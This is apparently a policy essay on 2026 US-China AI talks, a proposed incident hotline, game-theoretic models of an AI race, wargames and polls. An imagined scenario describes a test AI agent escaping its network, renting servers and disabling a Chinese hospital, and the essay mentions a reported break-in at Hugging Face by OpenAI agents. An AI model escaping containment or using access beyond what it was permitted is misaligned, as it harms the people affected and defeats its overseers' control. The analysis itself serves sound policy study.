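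Keeping humans "involved" is a weak protection, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a strike is involved but has little time to judge it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. He warned that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Verification would also be very difficult, since an inspector who examined a weapon in peacetime could not see how much time its operators would have in a war.

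Trump went further in public on 20 November, telling reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the countries would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He also had domestic reasons to sound more careful, because a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

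The announcement surprised people because Trump had spent the year opposing AI rules. At the APEC summit days earlier, he had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two leaders' positions as opposites. Trump's remarks are compatible with the announcement if he mainly objects to rules that other countries or international bodies would help write. He may accept a private arrangement with Xi that he would reject from the UN. If so, a global framework is unachievable while he is in office, except perhaps as a later extension of an existing agreement between Washington and Beijing.

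### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the two countries held the round of talks due in November. Analysts had expected it around the APEC summit, and Bessent had said that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. But neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a round, and neither government appears to have announced one. Officials could have met privately, or the governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. The conversation would be a poor substitute, because Trump and Xi would not have settled technical details such as how engineers should report a failed test.

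The incident channel also seems unfinished. In November, Bessent still described it as something the countries were establishing, and neither government has announced an opening date.

The next opportunity is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Chips may take up much of their time there. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China needed to stop a "spiral" of American export controls and should negotiate "night and day" before the summit. A modest but useful result on AI would be a date for the next round or the names of the offices that will run the channel.

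### What an incident channel needs

A government may not know that a company's AI agent has escaped from a test, so it needs a way to find out before it can use the channel to warn anyone. In this respect the channel differs from the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which journalists have compared it, because a government knows when it has launched a missile.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a requirement, a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to investigate an incident without disclosing it.

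The governments would next have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the September announcement left this open. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In earlier talks, the two governments had discussed incidents serious enough to be a matter of national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

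A channel with Triolo's threshold would give the earliest warning, but agents might trigger it often, and every report would expose a security failure to a rival. Chan's threshold would be easier for governments to accept, but the warning might arrive after damage such as a hospital closure. A national-security threshold would leave the most to the judgment of the reporting country, which also has the strongest reason to stay silent. The break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold but perhaps neither of the others.

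A channel also needs named offices with people on duty, and the White House text did not identify any. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They would need to know enough to understand a report and have the authority to send one without waiting days for permission. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders, so the offices would need a direct route to them.

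Finally, each country has to protect its secrets. Triolo believes the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but its survival would depend on how the governments handle sensitive information. A report may disclose what an unreleased model can do or which software flaw it exploited. If the receiving country used that information to copy the model or attack other targets, the sender would probably not report again. One solution is to include in the first message only what the other side needs to protect itself, and not how the model works.

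### An imagined incident

Suppose an American company is testing how well a new AI agent can find flaws in software. On Monday night the agent escapes from the closed test network and rents servers abroad. By Tuesday morning it has broken into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu, which has to turn away ambulances.

**Detection.** Chinese investigators see an attack from servers rented by an American customer, but can't tell whether it comes from criminals, a company or the American government. The company responsible may not know either. After the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, OpenAI took another week to establish that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. In this example, the company recognises its agent sooner, on Tuesday afternoon.

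The company reports to a federal office within hours if American law requires it. Otherwise, the channel may go unused while executives discuss their liability.

Under Triolo's rule, the office should warn China as soon as it learns that the agent has entered a Chinese system. Under Chan's, it must first learn that the hospital has stopped taking patients, which Chinese officials know but American officials don't. A threshold based on harm works badly for the country sending the warning, because it often cannot see the damage. Such a threshold works better if the country that suffers the harm can also use the channel to ask questions.

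An American duty officer messages a named Chinese counterpart that an agent has escaped from a commercial test and that no government ordered the attack. The officer gives the addresses of the rented servers and the time of the escape. It is harder to decide whether to share the flaw the agent used to enter the hospital. Chinese engineers need to know the flaw to fix it, but many American hospitals may use the same software, and American intelligence agencies may want to keep the flaw for themselves.

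Chinese officials must decide whether to trust the message, since a government that had ordered the attack would send the same one. They can check parts of it. For example, if the intrusion stops when the company shuts down the servers it has named, the American account becomes more credible. Earlier honest reports of smaller accidents would help even more, which is a good reason to use the channel before a crisis.

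If they believe the message, they block the addresses, repair the hospital's systems and send back records that help the company find other copies of the agent. If they do not believe it, or if no message comes, they may treat a software accident as an act of war.

Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from attacks carried out with AI. The hotline would do much less against attacks, because no government would use it to report its own. Either government could still use it to warn the other about criminals or terrorists, whom both want to stop.

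### A first step, or close to the limit?

Many analysts regard the talks as a beginning. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs but that analysts valued its working groups, which could help keep disputes from escalating. Sisson said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic short-term aim was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do at home to reduce them.

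Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, was more pessimistic about what could come next. After the September summit, he said its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. He argued that neither country wants to stop, because the United States would give up its lead in AI and China, which is close enough to believe it can catch up, would give up its chance to do so. McGuire still thought dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

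Events since then partly support both views. The leaders met as planned in Shenzhen although the new chip rule was three days old, and Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He came home with a commitment on a subject the September texts had left out, which is a little more than McGuire's judgment would suggest. But the commitment is unwritten, the guardrails have no content and the channel has no opening date. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who called the meeting the friendliest of the year, also said it would not change Washington's choice of strategic competition.

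McGuire is probably right about limits on AI development, which neither government has offered to discuss. He may be too pessimistic about warnings and testing, where a country can cooperate without slowing down. A written threshold, or a single real warning sent through the channel, would be good evidence for the optimists. McGuire's view will look stronger if the Miami summit passes and the countries still have no offices or dates.

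The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would "never have a problem" while they were both in charge, NDTV reported. Trump has about two years left in office. Technical offices that had worked together for those two years would have some chance of outlasting him, but an understanding known only from a television interview could easily disappear.

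### What Europe and India gain and lose

Europe and India would benefit if the channel prevented a conflict between the two largest AI powers, since a war or large cyberattack would harm them too. They would also benefit if Washington and Beijing agreed on a clear definition of an incident that other countries could adopt. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged the two countries to discuss AI's future, so supporters of global governance do not necessarily see a bilateral deal as a threat.

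A channel between the United States and China gives other countries no right to a warning. The June break-in affected Australia, a close American ally, and such a channel would not have helped it. Europe is somewhat better placed than India because the EU's AI Act includes reporting duties. India would probably have to rely on what companies or the American government chose to share.

Europe and India have no say in what the United States and China define as dangerous, which could affect their access to AI as well as their safety. Bessent's aim in May was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and the obvious way to do that is to stop developers from publishing their weights. Indian and European companies that build on published Chinese models would then lose them under an agreement their governments had not negotiated. The United States and China have announced no such plan,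 but it would suit them better than it would suit countries that depend on others for their models.

The G20 could give these countries a voice, because India and the EU are both members. But according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026), the United States cut back the group's agenda this year and treated the summit as a setting for the two leaders' meeting. Britain, which wants common safety standards, takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. It could ask the United States and China to share their definition of an incident and to pass on warnings that concern other countries. Neither request would require them to reveal much more than they had already told each other.

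## What formal models of a race predict

Washington and Beijing have talked about warnings and about human control of weapons, but neither has offered to limit its AI development. Formal models show when such an offer would make sense. A modeller gives each outcome a value, called a payoff, and works out which choice serves each player best. Because the results depend on the chosen values, a model can show which beliefs would have to change before restraint made sense, but it cannot predict what a government will do.

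### Prisoners, hunters and frightened states

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. In the story behind the name, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, but if both inform, both serve longer than if they had kept silent. Supporters of an AI race often see the contest this way, with racing bringing victory if the rival pauses and avoiding defeat if it doesn't.

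In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects help should wait for the stag, and one who doubts it should take the hare. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing plans alone. To cooperate, the hunters therefore need only reassurance that the other will too, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties or rewards that change what each stands to gain.

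The security dilemma explains how states that only want to be safe can lose trust in each other. One state builds data centres to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot tell whether they are for defence or attack, so it builds more of its own, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Rendall and colleagues expect AI to make this worse because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Each side could overestimate its own strength, and both could enter a war expecting to win.

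### A worked example

Two governments each choose whether to restrain AI development or race. The table shows the payoffs to one of them, and the other faces the same payoffs. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

An AI race can be modelled as a stag hunt, in which both governments do best if both restrain, but each does better to race if it expects the other to race. Suppose Beijing's payoff is 4 if both it and Washington restrain, 0 if it restrains alone, 3 if it races alone and 2 if both race. If Beijing thinks Washington will restrain with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from racing. Restraint is therefore better only if p is above 2/3. At p = 0.6, racing has the higher expected payoff, 2.6 against 2.4, although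 both governments would prefer mutual restraint.

Now suppose Beijing believes that racing alone would bring dominance, and values that outcome at 5 instead of 3. Racing then has an expected value of 3p + 2, which is greater than the 4p expected from restraint for any probability p. Even if Beijing were certain that Washington would hold back, it would get 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance can no longer make restraint the better choice for Beijing.

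A penalty can reduce the incentive to race. Let d be the probability that someone detects a state racing while its rival restrains itself, and k the loss the violator then suffers. Racing against a restrained rival then has an average payoff of 5 − dk, so mutual restraint becomes possible once dk exceeds 1. The penalty must exceed 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 10 if they catch one in ten. A later section covers the technical question of whether inspectors could catch any violations.

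Trust is still necessary even then, because Beijing gets 0 if it shows restraint while Washington races. Each government must believe there is at least a 2/(1 + dk) probability that the other will show restraint. When dk is barely above 1, each must be almost certain of this, and when dk reaches 2, the threshold is back at 2/3.

Europe makes agreement harder if it joins the race as a third competitor. Under the original payoffs, if restraint is worthwhile only when both rivals also restrain, the probability that both will do so must be above 2/3 for a power to choose restraint. If the rivals decide independently, each must restrain with probability above about 0.82, the square root of 2/3. Two rivals who are each 80% likely to restrain will both do so only 64% of the time, which is below the threshold. This calculation may be too pessimistic about Europe, which is far enough behind that the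 other two could perhaps tolerate its racing for a while. If Europe usually followed Washington, Beijing would also face something closer to the two-player game.

India is not in this race, so its signature on a declaration does not by itself change any number in the table. The signature helps only if it changes the racers' payoffs or what they expect of each other. When p is 0.6, racing has a slightly higher expected payoff than restraint. If India and other large markets refused AI services from a violator, and this lowered the payoff from racing alone to 2.5, racing would yield 2.3 and restraint 2.4. If a summit in New Delhi instead raised p to 0.7, racing would yield 2.7 and restraint 2.8. The declarations that India has signed contain no such refusal, so for now they could work only through expectations, which are not enough on their own in the prisoner's dilemma.

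### "Racing to the Precipice"

A government chooses whether to race and also influences how much care developers take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care teams choose to take when n teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. When μ is high, skill matters much more than skipping precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe one, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

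Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra danger in cases where the team would have won anyway. All teams are equally likely to win, so this cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

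s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en.

The probability of disaster is 1 − s. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up. With a lead of Δ, it chooses s = Δ/e, also capped at 1. The next table applies the equations with μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
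|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

*Probability of disaster.*

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and adding teams usually increases it. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. More teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

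Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. The race is usually most dangerous when every team's capability is public, though this can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability if both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

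This result is a reason for caution about one proposal in *The Closing Window*, that the United States and China tell each other how capable their internal systems are. If the two governments learned that they were level, both might relax their precautions. The result is not an argument against inspections, because the information in this model is about capability, not about whether a rival is keeping a promise. The model also assumes that teams choose only once, that they cannot watch each other, respond or make an agreement, and that a disaster is never worse for them than the victory of a hated rival.

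### What changes when disaster is worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removed that last restriction. In its model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either pauses or races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it causes a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on expert surveys. A safe victory is worth 1, and in a catastrophe both states lose C, which can be far greater than 1.

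According to the paper's formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about who can build the technology, will both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where pausing together and racing together are both stable. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. If the winner's advantage falls by 30%, a joint pause becomes stable when C is only about 0.8.

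A gap between the states makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will join a pause once C reaches 0.4, while the laggard will join only once C reaches 2.8. The leader expects to win even at a careful pace, but the laggard needs to take risks to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that human players who fall behind are similarly tempted to take risks.

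The model's assumptions favor a moratorium, since a pause removes all risk and the pausing states can still win. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control is also dated. The official actions they cite come from 2023 and 2024, before the Paris and New Delhi summit texts dropped most of the language about serious threats.

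*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In that model the catastrophe hits everyone, so it cancels out when a state compares moving first with moving second. If there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each state loses 100, whoever moves first, then each state expects to lose 10 either way, and the danger gives it no reason to wait. Roussel and colleagues avoid this result because a careful winner in their model is less likely to cause a disaster. A government's fear of AI will therefore restrain it only if it believes that its own restraint would reduce the risk.

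### What changes when rivals can watch each other

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which two firms respond to each other over time, each advancing until it stops for good. When the danger is high compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will then prefer to stop too. The paper proves that neither firm will go past a certain level of technology.

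Slow detection can destroy this restraint. A firm that stops may fall too far behind before its rival responds, so both may race until disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on trust, which Fudenberg and Koh use to mean the probability each firm gives to its rival being rational and not a fanatic that never stops. With low trust, the firms always race to disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race forever, and faster detection can make things worse because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

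Information about a rival's conduct can help even if information about its capability is dangerous, so a framework might do better to reveal whether a country has started a prohibited training run than to publish a ranking of countries by capability.

The same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, let firms pause and resume in a September paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, a safety threshold rises steadily as research and institutions improve, and disaster is possible only while the most capable system is above it. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, both racing and "pacing" (advancing capability roughly as fast as the threshold rises) are possible. When the danger is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

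Pacing together is at least as profitable as racing together from the threshold when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Here λ is a constant yearly risk equivalent to the dangers of racing, g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum speed of development, and α − β is the growth in each firm's profits when both race. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the yearly risk must be at least 5%. Faster safety research lowers this minimum, so it can make restraint more attractive as well as make AI safer. But if firms can hide new capabilities before release, one that cheats can build a larger lead before others react, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

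Both papers describe firms, though the economists suggest that the results may apply to the United States and China. Pacing might be easier for governments because they have citizens to protect, while the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. It might also be harder for governments, because those that fear military defeat face a worse loss than market share.

Later work supports the 2013 result on the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more developers shifts resources towards speed. A framework that helped many countries build their own frontier models might therefore be fairer but more dangerous. Giving those countries access to existing models would not add competitors in the same way.

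### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They accept much of their opponents' view, including that artificial general intelligence may come soon and could bring dominance.

**Racing increases the risk of catastrophe.** The philosophers list five dangers: AI that seizes power against its makers' wishes, misuse by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Alignment research, which tries to make AI act as its designers intend, addresses only the first. The others require laws, diplomacy and social change, which take time. Racing also hurts alignment research. If development moves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and a test that reveals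 a danger is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slower development would also slow safety research. That is a reasonable point about alignment, but it does little to address the danger of war or misuse.

**Victory may not bring dominance.** A country with the thirtieth generation of AI might dominate one with the fifteenth, but not one with the twenty-ninth. Spies could steal the leader's model, and a desperate rival could sabotage the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the winning system.

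**Racing provokes the rival to race** by making restraint look dangerous. This premise fails if the rival will race whatever happens. The philosophers do not say what a state should do in that case, and they think it unrealistic for a state to be certain of it. But in the worked example, a one-in-three chance that the rival will race is enough to remove the advantage of restraint.

**Cooperation can make restraint more valuable.** The philosophers present their argument in a series of payoff tables, and warn that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

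| Stage of the argument | Both restrain | Restrain alone | Race alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing supporters' view | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| After doubting dominance | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| After adding cooperation | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

They say that racing stops being the dominant strategy in the third row, which is true only of strict dominance. Racing there has the same payoff as restraint if the rival restrains and a higher one if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. Only the last row produces a real stag hunt, and the gain from 3 to 5 depends on cooperation working. The philosophers admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing an agreement. Their case is much stronger as a warning about the harm from racing than as proof that restraint is safe.

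Rendall and colleagues argue that a state that feared permanent subordination might attack first, as states have done before when they expected a rival to overtake them. Taiwan makes this danger more concrete because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between China and the United States. However, Rendall and colleagues add that officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war to prevent it.

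It also proposes that countries give their rivals methods that make AI safer. This needs no treaty, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the models, sharing safety methods would lower the probability of disaster even if both countries kept racing. It might also make racing look safer, and so weaken the incentive to stop.

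### The case for keeping a lead

Aschenbrenner's case for a large American lead assumes that superintelligence will bring dominance and that an authoritarian rival will build it if it can. The 2013 model partly supports his claim that a leader could use some of its lead to improve safety. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its capability lead divided by the enmity between rivals (Δ/e), so a bigger lead allows more precautions. The danger is greatest when two rivals are nearly equal, and public comparisons in early 2025 showed the United States and China close to that point. On this view, American chip controls could make the world safer by widening the gap.

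The strongest reply is that a policy that doubles both the lead and enmity leaves Δ/e unchanged. Chinese officials already describe the chip controls as coercion, so enmity is a significant side effect. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard may keep racing after a frightened leader has paused. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if everything went to plan, an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

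A lead thus helps safety only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down and the rival believes that it will. An American commitment to slow down at a specified danger level would be some evidence of that willingness, but the administration has not made one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a different approach, "mutually assured AI malfunction", which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. States would deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that came close. The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

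The proposal assumes that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that sabotage would be cheaper and more reliable than trying to win the race. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every government understood this, none would start a project that others were sure to destroy. In the worked example, rivals would impose the penalty k themselves, without a treaty.

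Better defences could make this arrangement very dangerous. Once a project can resist hackers and saboteurs, rivals can attack it only with missiles, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. A government could also attack in the mistaken belief that a data centre was training a forbidden model. Let f be the probability of such a false alarm against a state that is restraining itself. The payoff from restraint is now 4 − fk, and mutual restraint is possible only if (d − f)k exceeds 1. If spies detect 50% of real violations but raise false alarms in 40% of innocent cases, the penalty k must be greater than 10. If a false alarm is as likely as the detection of a real violation, no penalty is large enough, and a harsher one only adds to the damage.

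Supporters of deterrence can reply that an unrestrained race might also end in nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this and do not claim to know which risk is greater. They expect deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually reduce the need for huge data centres that an enemy can find and hit. Deterrence might give states time to reach an agreement, but the hostility it creates could also prevent one.

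### The assumptions that decide the outcome

Most of the disagreement is about whether racing while others hold back is worth more than mutual restraint, and whether a country's own restraint makes disaster less likely. If mutual restraint is worth more, governments need reassurance, and summits, incident channels and honest reports can provide some. If racing alone is worth more, they need penalties or rewards. A government that thinks someone else will build the dangerous system anyway has little reason to hold back, however frightened it is.

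Neither belief is easy to test in advance. The Trump administration's aim of dominance suggests that it values winning highly, and Trump's dismissal of fears for human survival suggests that he gives little weight to disaster. In these models, that combination makes a race most likely. His later talk of guardrails is weak evidence that his view has changed.

Governments can also change the payoffs without punishing anyone. China wants American chips, and Washington could offer some in return for restraint it could verify. In the example, that would raise China's payoff from mutual restraint from 4 to perhaps 6, more than the 5 it could get by racing alone. The same chips would help China if it later broke the agreement, so Washington would have to release them in stages.

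## What experiments, policy exercises and surveys found

Researchers can check parts of the formal models through experiments in which people play a racing game for money, exercises in which experts manage an imagined crisis, and surveys of what the public wants. Participants don't risk losing a war, so the results are better evidence about how people reason under rivalry than about what the US or Chinese government would do.

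### A race between paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 online participants each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race could end at any time after five rounds and lasted nine on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players won 50 each.

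A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. It reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe would each earn 68, but in the 90% group each would have only a one in ten chance of keeping them. Players in that group still often chose Unsafe, even though they would do far better on average if both chose Safe.

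The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. By the study's regression estimates, when the race was level, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it later. The experiment found no support for two predictions the researchers had made beforehand: that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter.

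The evidence for the finding in the study's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the leading player was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. None of these later analyses was planned, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies heavily on them. Players from South Africa made up 44% of the sample, and none of the players was a government official facing a rival state.

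The players' habit of copying a rival's last move fits the stag hunt, but their weak response to risk fits the models less well. The study's own analysis of the game implies that players facing a 90% risk should start with Safe and then copy each other. Real players facing that risk did not behave so differently from those facing 60%. A treaty penalty might therefore need to be more visible, or more certain, than the calculations imply.

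In this game, only a rival's cooperation encouraged a player to cooperate. The experiment did not test communication, penalties from others or voluntary commitments, and the researchers list commitment, monitoring, liability and a coordinated slowdown as subjects for later work. It also left out the possibility of a disaster that would hurt both players, which is the main reason governments might want an agreement on serious AI threats.

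### Experts in an imagined crisis

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the AI race. Typically, four teams represent technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. The game's developers reported in 2024 that the companies generally ended up racing each other, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. Rendall and colleagues feared this kind of preventive war, though ordering an attack is much easier in a game.

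TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator, not the players, decided that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. When Washington actually tightened its chip controls in November 2026, though by much less, Trump and Xi still met three days later.

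Because moderators have this much influence, the number of games that ended in agreement would be weak evidence of how likely a real agreement is. Designers who make verification easy or catastrophe likely will see more agreements. The games are more useful for showing which moves experienced people consider, which here included the use of force.

RAND, an American research organisation, has run the larger programme. Girven counts 52 sessions in a year, based on nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players per session. According to RAND, the players act as the senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to the president. No player has the authority to accept or refuse an offer on China's behalf, so the sessions can show whether Americans would propose an agreement but not whether the two countries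 would reach one.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who saw an advantage in moving first wanted a more aggressive response. This finding agrees with the formal models.

Other RAND scenarios produced mostly domestic plans. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players facing an AI-driven robot insurgency wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists as priorities early warning of biological threats, monitoring of how AI capabilities spread, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. Early warning would work better if China shared what it knew, so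 these priorities are compatible with an incident channel, although more spying could make such a channel harder to run.

### Do Americans want to slow down?

In five national polls in 2026, majorities thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the wording of each poll.

| Poll | Sample | Answer | All | Republicans |
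|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | US companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | US companies should slow down or stop until the safety of powerful systems can be evaluated | 77% | Not published |
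| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were a week apart, and their results differ by 22 percentage points, probably in large part because of their wording. Quinnipiac asked about a slowdown that would allow AI systems to be evaluated, after which companies could speed up again, while CBS asked only about speed. The share who wanted companies to stop completely was 30% in the Quinnipiac poll and 12% in the CBS one. A proposal for a temporary, conditional limit may therefore attract more support than a call for a general pause.

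Mentioning China also changes the answers, but not always in the same direction. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The question did not require voters to accept that America might lose its lead by being cautious. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters that did require this, and a majority still preferred stricter regulation.

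By September, opinion on that trade-off looked more evenly divided. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. The April survey was about regulation and the September one about slowing down, so they do not prove that opinion shifted. The split fits the formal models, in which fear of AI alone is not enough to justify restraint.

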